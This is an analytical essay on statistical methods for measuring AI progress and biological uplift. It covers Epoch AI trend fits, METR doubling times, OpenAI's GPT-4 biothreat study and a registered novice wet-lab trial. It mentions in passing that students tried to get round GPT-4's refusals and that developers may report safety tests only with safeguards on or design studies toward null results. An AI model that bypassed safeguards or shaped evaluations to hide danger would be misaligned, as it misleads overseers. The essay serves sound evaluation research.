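At each step, Epoch calculated the typical size of the error for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to use six months as the main horizon, as a compromise between the need for a real test of forecasting and the short span of the data. With five horizons and eight curves, an analyst who chose the horizon afterwards could probably find one that favoured the curve they preferred.

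Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One version interpolated between frontier releases, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

To see how stable the ranking was, Epoch dropped one observation at a time and ranked the curves again. In the versions with daily data, it dropped a continuous block of 10% of the observations instead. A curve joined the set of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the repeats. When single observations are dropped from a dataset of 20 or fewer, beating the winner once is enough. Epoch presents the check as a rough guide to which curves are close to the best, not as a formal test.

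The windows overlap, so the ranking rests on less evidence than their number suggests. Fewer than four separate six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the report's publication, and reasoning models arrived during one of them. The split may also have performed well partly because of hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, and Epoch does not explain in its description of the method how the split makes forecasts from windows that contain no reasoning models.

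### Three measures with a break and one without

The reasoning split performed best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models show a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. For any single measure, several faster-than-linear curves also forecast well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

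The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Around the time the first reasoning models appeared, developers also began to use more computing power for each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

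A single line fitted WeirdML V2 best. Epoch suggests that the difference may arise because this benchmark gives models only five attempts and no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also warns that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves little power to detect a break.

Halving the early period reduces statistical power considerably. If models appear at a steady rate, it also halves the number of models in that period, and the standard error of the early slope becomes about 2.8 times as large. The first WeirdML window ended in January 2025, after reasoning models had appeared, so no forecast relied only on data from before they appeared. An interval for the change in slope would have shown how large an acceleration the WeirdML data still allow. Without one, the good fit of a single line is weak evidence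 that progress on these tasks stayed steady.

### What forecast accuracy leaves open

Cross-validation protects against curves that are flexible enough to fit noise. A curve with nine parameters passes through all nine models in the earlier example, but it would usually predict the tenth badly because it follows their noise. However, a curve that forecasts well can still absorb an acceleration into the baseline.

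Suppose an index rises by 7 points a year for two years and by 14 points a year for the next two, with many evenly spaced models and no noise. The best-fitting quadratic is never more than 1.3 points off during those four years. Six months after the data end, its prediction is 2.8 points too high, while that of the best-fitting straight line is 5.3 points too low. If these were the only candidates, cross-validation would probably favour the quadratic. An analyst who used it as the baseline would find no sudden acceleration in the past, and would mistake continued growth at 14 points a year for a slowdown.

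Real forecasts can also be insensitive to a change of slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, found that a straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's scores only slightly. Yet the paper's fit to the whole series put the slope after April 2024 at almost twice the earlier one.

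Curves with similar forecast errors can have different implications for whether progress is still speeding up. The reasoning split implies that the pace rose once and has been steady since, while a quadratic implies that it is still rising. Six-month forecasts can hardly distinguish the two. They also don't show how much of an acceleration each curve would hide. To find that out, an analyst has to add a known acceleration to the data and check how much of it the fit recovers.

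### When a past acceleration becomes the baseline

By September 2026, Epoch AI was using the split to describe normal progress. It reports that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. For each line, it gives a 90% prediction interval, the range in which the next frontier model should fall nine times out of ten.

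Whether a model counts as a departure from the trend depends on which trend is used as the baseline. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, which was 3.5 points above the top of the interval around the non-reasoning trend (139.2) but within the interval around the reasoning trend (137.6 to 144.2). Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was half a point above the reasoning trend but about 19 points above an extension of the non-reasoning trend.

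Accepting the reasoning trend as the baseline also makes the next acceleration harder to detect. A pace of 28 points a year would be double the reasoning trend but more than four times the non-reasoning trend. If the pace had doubled on the day Fable 5 appeared, models on the new path would have stayed within Epoch's interval until about mid-November, five months later.

The reasoning trend is a sensible baseline for asking whether anything has changed since 2025, but not for measuring how much progress has sped up since GPT-4. The non-reasoning trend is also becoming harder to check. For simplicity, Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model. Release date alone has determined the category since then, so there are no newer data points for estimating where the non-reasoning trend would have gone.

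Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the post-2024 trend of Epoch's index, although Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Epoch had recently identified the pace of that trend as an acceleration, so "on trend" here means matching the faster pace.

### Three doubling times for one series

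An analyst can make a similar choice by keeping the same type of curve and changing where the data begin. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with more tasks. The estimated doubling time was 196 days for the full series from 2019, 131 days for the data since 2023 and 89 days for the data since 2024.

If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. The table applies this factor to Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. For simplicity, all three trends start from that value, although the fitted lines pass above or below it.

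| Start of the data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Prediction for November 2026 | A new model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | Just over twice the prediction |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | Close to the prediction |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | Less than half the prediction |

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, about a factor of two in each direction. If an analyst counts only larger misses as departures from the prediction, the 40-hour model is well above the prediction based on the full series, consistent with the one based on data since 2023, and well below the one based on data since 2024.

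METR could not have tested these predictions with its existing tasks, because all three exceed 16 hours and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The title of its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

The published error bars do not account for the choice of starting date, because METR resampled tasks and runs but kept the starting date fixed. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both of the other estimates. The doubling time since 2023 also depends on the choice of tasks, and was 165 days with the previous set. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

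The horizon scale may create part of the speed-up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how task length relates to difficulty for AI, using 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight-line baseline in log time does not account for this difference.

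Frontier models passed through much of the easy range between May 2024 and February 2025. METR's horizon estimates rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. The easy range probably makes the 89-day figure too short, but it is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up, because 113 days is still far shorter than 196.

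Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Moving the start of the data from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time. The check could not test for the bias that would arise if METR had assigned its more skilled people to the harder tasks.

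### A doubling planted in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a simulated acceleration, which forecast comparisons do not test. They simulated models whose capability rose along a straight line and then, from a chosen date, twice as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old pace. In their example settings, 600 models appeared over ten years, each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and scores near 0% or 100% were discarded. The researchers then estimated capabilities from the remaining scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, and flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a threshold.

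When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected this delay most. Raising it from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The researchers were surprised that a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a doubling.

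The method also raised many false alarms. On average, it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a fifth of the periods under study contained a real doubling and the method detected them all, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. The paper therefore recommends the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. Epoch AI's public summary says that the simulations "reliably detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months" and omits the false alarm rate.

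The fast detection and the false alarms may both come from estimating a slope from two or three months of scores. Such an estimate varies a great deal, so it can easily cross a threshold by chance. That would also explain why the size of the speed-up made so little difference.

The real data meet only some of the simulation's assumptions. The paper's dataset has scores for about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks, close to the quarter in the simulation. But it has only 179 models and 1,324 scores, while the example settings produce about 4,500 scores before the researchers discard the extreme ones. The simulated models also all lie close to one trend, with a typical scatter equal to about a month of progress. Real models released in the same month can differ by more than a year of progress, and few of them are informative about the frontier. Only 13 models set a new high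 for reasoning models on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven to eight weeks, so two or three months of real data would often add just one or two new highs after the break.

The simulation also generates scores with the equation that the researchers use to analyse them, which describes each model's ability with a single number. Real models have more varied strengths. Claude models, for example, did better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The simulated trend before the break is exactly straight, so the false alarm rate does not include alarms caused by a real trend that curves gently. The simulated speed-up begins on a single day, although Epoch acknowledges that a real one might build up gradually.

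Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores and placed the break in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. The method would therefore not have flagged the acceleration that Epoch AI later adopted as its baseline. A later Epoch analysis also put the break in April 2024, with growth rising from about 8 to 15 points a year, and found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon from October 2024.

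The April date is five months before the first reasoning models, but they could still be the cause. In Epoch's September figures, the reasoning trend starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one, and the two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that allows a bend but no jump would tend to put the bend between February and September, even if nothing changed before reasoning models arrived.

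## Two biology studies and what pre-registration changed

In studies of people, researchers can use a control group as the baseline instead of a trend line. The control group's results do not depend on how well the group with AI does, so the baseline cannot shift to absorb the effect. But a small control group gives an imprecise baseline, and the researchers still choose which outcome to compare and how strict a test to apply. Those choices need scrutiny when the organisation running the study would prefer to find no effect.

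Two studies have tested whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) help people with biology that could be misused. In the first, OpenAI found gains, then applied a correction that left none of them statistically significant. In the second, researchers chose their main outcome in advance, but so few people achieved it that they could conclude little from the comparison.

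### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment to test whether GPT-4, then the company's leading model, gave people better access to information about biological weapons than the internet already did. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people could use only the internet and 25 could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 access had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

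Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation on ten-point scales. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how difficult participants found each task. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the scores do not show whether anyone could have carried out a plan.

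OpenAI compared the averages for every metric, task and cohort with one-sided t-tests, which check whether a gain is larger than chance would usually produce. It applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit false positives across many tests. If the correction covered all five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, there were 50 tests, and each needed a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. No gain met the corrected threshold. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and called the result inconclusive. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that metric and made no correction.

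Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the footnote undermined the conclusion. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious one, that people with GPT-4 would be more accurate. He regarded the correction as the reverse of p-hacking, in which researchers try many tests until one is significant, though he guessed that OpenAI had made the mistake innocently. He wanted the study repeated with more experts and a single pre-registered test without the correction.

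The correction made true differences much harder to detect in a study of this size. With 25 people on each side, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.71 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, that chance falls to 24%, and the difference would have to be 1.17 standard deviations to bring it back to 80%. The correction did not change OpenAI's estimated gains, so a reader could still recover them by ignoring the significance result, whereas absorption would have shrunk them.

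Some of Marcus's own evidence is weaker than he suggests. On all five tasks, more experts reached an accuracy of 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, which he compares to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include more of the abler experts, all five comparisons would be skewed in its favor. He also notes that four of 25 experts reached that score on the formulation task with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance alone would still put at least four of those five experts in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time.

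OpenAI had already conceded part of Marcus's argument in its report. It warned that standard methods guard mainly against false positives, although false negatives may be far more harmful in a risk evaluation. It also acknowledged that a study with 100 participants could detect only very large effects. The company had kept the number down partly because each participant would learn something about creating biological threats.

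Total accuracy was a natural choice for the main test, but an analyst who had seen the results could have argued for completeness or the number of high scores. OpenAI's report does not mention a primary outcome chosen in advance. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its primary outcome, it could have used the full 5% level for that test, with no need to argue about the correction afterwards.

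### A registered trial in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did name their main outcome in advance, and they tested practical work. Their research nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials and equipment.

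The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The five tasks together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

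Before the work began, Hong and colleagues registered success at all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production) as their primary outcome. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The strongest result for a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). People with LLMs also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because it excludes people based on their attendance after they were assigned to groups.

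Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also measured how far each participant got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model of these steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further. Anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task can carry through to the end. The 21 steps are therefore weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

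The choice of steps also affected the result. For virus production, the registered halfway mark was getting more than 25% of the cells to produce a fluorescent protein. The groups reached it at nearly equal rates, 13.0% with LLMs and 13.2% without. The later analysis by steps used a 5% threshold, and the LLM group was ahead on that measure. A lower threshold is a reasonable way to capture partial progress, but the registration lets readers see that it was not the original one.

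### Why nine successes say so little

The interval for the primary outcome is wide because the precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of successes. If a of n₁ people succeed in one group and b of n₂ in the other, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

With 4 successes out of 77 in one group and 5 out of 76 in the other, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.65, and nearly all of it comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5. If each group had been ten times as large with the same nine successes, the standard error would have been 0.67. A standard error of 0.65 means the 95% interval extends by a factor of 3.6 on either side of the estimated ratio, from about 0.22 to 2.8. The more exact method that Hong and colleagues used gives 0.24 to 2.62.

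Moving one success from the internet group to the LLM group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.23 and its approximate upper limit to 4.4. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

Much of the uncertainty is in the baseline. The control group's five successes in 76 are compatible with a true success rate from 2.8% to 14.5%, a fivefold range. The LLM group would have needed 13 successes, or 2.6 times the control rate, for a significant result at the 5% level. Ten successes, twice the control group's number, would not have been significant.

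Hong and colleagues had planned for a much higher baseline than they found. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without LLMs and 40.4% with them, and chose a sample size that would give them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. They calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

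The trial was more informative about absolute gains than about relative ones. The difference in success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. This excludes the 21.6-point gain in the researchers' plan and the 15-point gain that biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted in a companion survey. On average, they forecast success rates of 12% without LLMs and 27% with them. But the interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes both the 2.15 implied by the plan and the 2.25 implied by the forecasts.

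One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The surprise was partly about the baseline, because novices without AI did only about half as well as the forecasters expected. A prediction that LLMs would roughly double the success rate was still tenable after the trial.

### Borrowing strength from other tasks

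Participants had only nine successes on the primary outcome but 279 on the individual tasks, so after the trial Hong and colleagues fitted several Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks. From these they chose a hierarchical model, which treats the effects of LLMs on the five tasks as related but not necessarily equal. The model uses *partial pooling*, which moves the estimate for each task towards the average of all the tasks, and moves it further if the task's own data are weak.

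A simplified version shows how this works. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio compares the odds of the two groups. Suppose the logarithms of the true odds ratios scatter around a common mean with standard deviation τ, and the estimate for one task has standard error s. The partially pooled estimate, still on the logarithmic scale, is

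pooled estimate = (1 − B) × task's own estimate + B × common mean, where B = s² / (s² + τ²)

For molecular cloning, s is 0.43. If τ is 0.3, B is 0.67, so two thirds of the weight goes to the common mean. The table applies the formula to the trial's results but leaves out differences between participants, which the researchers' model includes.

| Task | Successes, internet only (of 76) | Successes with LLMs (of 77) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after partial pooling |
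|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 | 63 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 1.65 | 1.46 |
| RNA measurement | 5 | 8 | 1.65 | 1.44 |

Pooling turns the apparent harm in cloning into an apparent benefit. This improves the estimate if the lower success rate was bad luck, but there is some reason to think that cloning really was different. In the chat logs, the LLMs often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning, but gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture.

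Partial pooling can therefore absorb an effect that is specific to one task. If the odds ratio for virus production had been 5, with everything else in the example unchanged, pooling would have reduced it to 2.3. A full analysis would shrink such an outlier less because it would estimate a larger spread between tasks, but five tasks are too few to estimate that spread well.

The tasks are also not entirely separate evidence, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 26% produced the virus with LLMs and 21% without, a ratio of 1.23, compared with 1.54 among all participants. Counting both tasks may therefore count the gain in cell culture twice, since it may account for about half of the apparent gain in virus production.

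Hong and colleagues chose between four models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others and adds up the log probabilities of the actual outcomes, so higher totals are better. The two models that allowed for differences in skill between participants scored −309.0 with partial pooling and −310.8 without it, compared with −362.7 and −364.9 for the two that ignored individual skill.

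Cross-validation thus showed clearly that participants differed in skill, but it provided almost no evidence about whether to pool the tasks, which is the choice that matters for estimating the effect of LLMs. The pooled model's advantage of 1.8, spread over 765 outcomes, means that it gave each outcome about 0.2% more probability on average. Hong and colleagues report that the overall estimates were broadly similar in all four models, though the estimates for individual tasks differed. That similarity supports the overall estimates better than the cross-validation scores do.

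The chosen model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks together. The observed ratio was 0.79, so using information from the individual tasks reversed the direction of the estimate. For a new task of the same general kind, the model estimates a ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

### What the limit of 2.62 assumes

Hong and colleagues conclude that the trial probably rules out effects larger than 2.62-fold on a typical task. This limit comes from the hierarchical model and applies to one imagined task. The upper limit for the primary outcome, completing all three core tasks, is coincidentally also 2.62, but it comes from the nine successes.

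The doubts are about the model's assumptions. If those hold, the conclusion is slightly cautious, because the interval leaves 2.5% of the probability above 2.62, and a one-sided 95% bound from the same model would be about 2.4.

The easier a task is, the lower its maximum possible risk ratio. In micropipetting, 78% of the control group succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.29 even if everyone with an LLM had succeeded. For cell culture the maximum was 1.81. These were two of the five tasks used to estimate a typical effect, and neither could have shown a 2.62-fold effect. The same help also produces different risk ratios on tasks of different difficulty. Tripling the odds of success gives a risk ratio of only 1.18 at the control group's rate for micropipetting, but 2.65 at its rate for the core sequence. A bound for a typical task is therefore a poor guide to the hardest steps,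 which are the most likely to stop a novice.

The model's priors also matter, particularly the one for the spread between tasks (τ). Hong and colleagues describe their priors in the paper only as "weakly informative", though they have published the code. In the simplified version above, the upper end of the 95% interval for a new task's odds ratio is 2.0 if all tasks share one effect (τ = 0), 2.9 if τ is 0.3 and 5.3 if τ is 0.6. The five results agree rather well, but they would agree at least this well about 6% of the time even if τ were 0.6. The data alone therefore can't establish which of these limits is right, and the model's estimate depends partly on the prior.

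The participants were novices from the Boston area who had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the models. A determined person with more practice might gain more. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, and treat this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But it is little evidence against such a link, because they estimated that the odds of success rose by 39% for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from a 29% decrease to a 173% increase.

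Finally, the models dated from mid-2025, so the limit does not apply to later ones. They were mainly OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, with GPT-5 added in August. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer systems built specifically for biology.

With these conditions, the claim is fair for tasks like the five in the trial and for people like the participants. But the conditions are easily lost when the claim is repeated. For example, Active Site's public summary gives the registered result and then an uplift of between 0.69 and 2.4 times for the average novice, without mentioning that this range comes from a model the researchers chose after the trial.

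### What registration fixed and what it left open

Hong and colleagues made several changes after registering the trial, and one of them changed whether a result was statistically significant. They originally planned to compare success rates with a z-test, which relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare. In the detailed analysis plan, they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which remains valid for small numbers but is more conservative. Cell culture had enough successes for either test to be acceptable, but the z-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.042 and Fisher's test gives 0.059.

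The researchers registered the new test before unblinding (learning who had been in which group), so they could not have known which result it would favour. Without that registration, readers of a company's report on its own product might suspect that someone had picked the test that made the gain non-significant. After the trial but before unblinding, the researchers also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, which made success easier for both groups.

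They did not correct for multiple comparisons across the individual tasks, reasoning that each task measures a separate skill. OpenAI made the opposite choice. A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would have required a p-value below 0.0125, and even the result for regular attenders in cell culture would have missed that threshold. The paper gives the uncorrected values, so readers can apply the stricter rule themselves.

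Registration also prevented the researchers from choosing their headline after seeing the results. With five tasks, 22 steps and measures of speed, they could have presented the trial as evidence either that LLMs help novices or that they do not. Instead, they had to report the outcome they had registered, a comparison of four successes with five, even though it was their least informative result.

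But registering the outcome could not make it more common. Hong and colleagues had chosen a demanding outcome and an optimistic estimate of the baseline, and the registration recorded both. Registration also doesn't make a comparison suitable for the question. If OpenAI had registered its comparison for students, it would still have measured a version of GPT-4 that often refused to help. A straight trend line registered in advance will still mislead if the true trend is curved, and so will a control group that secretly uses AI or a protocol that could not reveal a difference between any two groups.

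### The incentive to find nothing

Researchers in most fields have more to gain from a significant result than from a null one, and pre-registration spread largely as a defence against false positives. An AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous uplift has the opposite incentive, because a null result makes it easier to release the model. The developer can make a null result more likely by recruiting too few people, setting a demanding outcome, or correcting strictly for many comparisons. It can also leave an unwelcome study unpublished.

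There is little direct evidence that AI developers do this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, draws mainly on examples from other industries. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and the tobacco industry promoted flawed research and funded sympathetic scientists. The paper also cites AI developers that report only tests of models with safeguards switched on, which can make the models seem less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Other developers have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, though in general capability tests rather than safety tests.

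These cases show that companies have selectively reported evidence of safety when they had reason to, but not that any AI developer has hidden an uplift study. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have overturned their conclusions and whether they wrote this down in advance. A null result is more informative if readers know what the developer would have counted as a positive one.

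Even the trial by Hong and colleagues had some connection to the AI industry. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and nothing suggests that they influenced the results. If the board had refused to authorise publication, outsiders could have asked what happened to the trial because it was publicly registered.

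*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for uplift studies that reverse the usual priorities by guarding more against missing a real effect than against a false alarm. Researchers would decide on the smallest effect that matters for safety and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Corrections for multiple comparisons would be lenient, and researchers would publish the raw p-values beside the corrected ones. To claim that a model is safe, they would have to show with an equivalence test that the effect lies within limits set in advance; a non-significant difference would not be enough. National AI safety institutes would run a secure register and review the methods before data collection, so that sensitive protocols could stay out of public view.

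The rules would have exposed the weaknesses of both studies beforehand, but the sample size needed depends heavily on the smallest effect researchers choose. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example. The table below shows approximately how many people each group would need, at the control group's success rate of 6.6%, for one-sided tests at the 5% level with 95% power.

| Smallest effect of concern | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out if LLMs have no effect |
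|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 44 | 120 |
| Threefold | 140 | 255 |
| Twofold | 440 | 640 |

Ruling out an effect takes more people than detecting one, because when there is no effect both groups have few successes and the ratio between them is imprecise. A study with 95% power to detect an effect can therefore be too small to support a claim of safety. Hong and colleagues had about 76 people per group, which was enough to detect a fivefold effect but too few to be confident in advance of ruling one out. Their registered result did rule it out, because its upper limit was 2.62.

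Whether a fivefold effect is the right limit depends partly on what such an effect would mean outside the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans. Anyone who finds a smaller increase unacceptable would need a lower limit and a larger trial. A developer hoping for reassurance could register a fivefold limit, follow the rules exactly and report success while a threefold effect went undetected. Reviewers of a register would have to examine the choice of limit as closely as the choice of test.

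Larger trials are expensive but not prohibitively so. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial. Most of the cost was fixed, and the organiser considers a shortage of skilled staff the main obstacle. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmarks that developers use for each release. This would work only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

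## Control groups that already use AI

A control group shows what people achieve without AI only if its members work without it. If some of them use AI anyway, which researchers call contamination, part of AI's benefit enters the baseline and the measured gain shrinks, even without curve fitting.

Suppose that 30% of people succeed at a task without AI and 50% succeed with it, a true gain of 20 points. If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, that group's success rate is

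control rate = (1 − c) × rate without AI + c × rate with AI

Subtracting this from the rate with AI gives

measured gain = (1 − c) × true gain

With c = 0.4, the control group succeeds 38% of the time and the measured gain is 12 points. The absorption equals c, so the measured gain leaves out 40% of the effect.

A gain of 12 points is harder to detect than one of 20. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a trial needs about 90 people per group to tell 30% from 50%, but about 265 to tell 38% from 50%. Recruiting more people does not remove the bias. With 265 people per group, the typical one-sided 95% upper bound is 19 points, just below the true gain of 20. With 1,000 per group, the bound falls to 15.6 points, so the larger trial wrongly rules out the true gain by a wider margin.

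Researchers who know c can divide the measured gain and its standard error by 1 − c. In the example, this restores the 20 points and makes the standard error two thirds larger. If they know only that c is between 0.2 and 0.6, the corrected gain could be from 15 to 30 points, before accounting for sampling error.

The correction also assumes that people who break the rule gain as much from AI as everyone else. They may well break it because they expect AI to help them more. If AI adds 35 points for the 40% who break the rule and 10 points for the rest, the average gain is still 20, but the trial measures only 6. Dividing by 0.6 then gives 10 points, half the true average.

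### Keeping AI out

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and all but one were randomised trials. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews are a limited guide to what developers do internally.

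One interviewee expected the control group to cheat more than in a drug trial, where it probably cannot get the drug. The risk is greatest when the control group has internet access. AI can also help people who never use it, because participants in the same class or laboratory share what they have learned.

The interviewees suggested blocking AI sites on the network, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial, or lending out restricted laptops. Researchers can also keep the groups apart, monitor their AI use, and offer an amnesty at the end so that participants admit to breaking the rules. Paying participants for success makes them try as hard as they would in real life, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

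Some interviewees proposed excluding people who broke the rules, but this can make the bias worse. Suppose the 40% who cheat are weaker participants, who would succeed 15% of the time without AI, compared with 40% for the others, and AI adds 20 points for everyone. If the cheaters stay in, the trial measures a gain of 12 points. Excluding them raises the control group's success rate from 38% to 40% and lowers the measured gain to 10 points, because the AI group still includes its share of weaker participants. Keeping everyone in the analysis and using the monitoring data to estimate c is usually safer.

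### What each comparison measures

Even when a control group follows the rules perfectly, a study measures only the effect relative to what those rules allow the group to use. Paskov and colleagues found that this varied widely. Some studies gave the control group only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or alternative software.

| What the control group has | Question | Main difficulty |
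|---|---|---|
| Its usual tools, but no AI | How much does AI add to people's other tools? | Everyday software increasingly includes AI |
| The internet with AI blocked | How much does AI add to web search? | Search engines may use AI themselves |
| The online resources of 2023 | How much more can people do than in 2023? | Nobody can recreate the web of 2023, which already offered some chatbots |
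| The previous generation of models | How much does the new model add? | The comparison moves with every release |

*Absolute uplift* is the gain over a fixed comparison, such as web search without AI. *Marginal uplift* is the gain over the AI that people already have. A developer that measures only marginal uplift can fail to notice that its models have passed a danger threshold.

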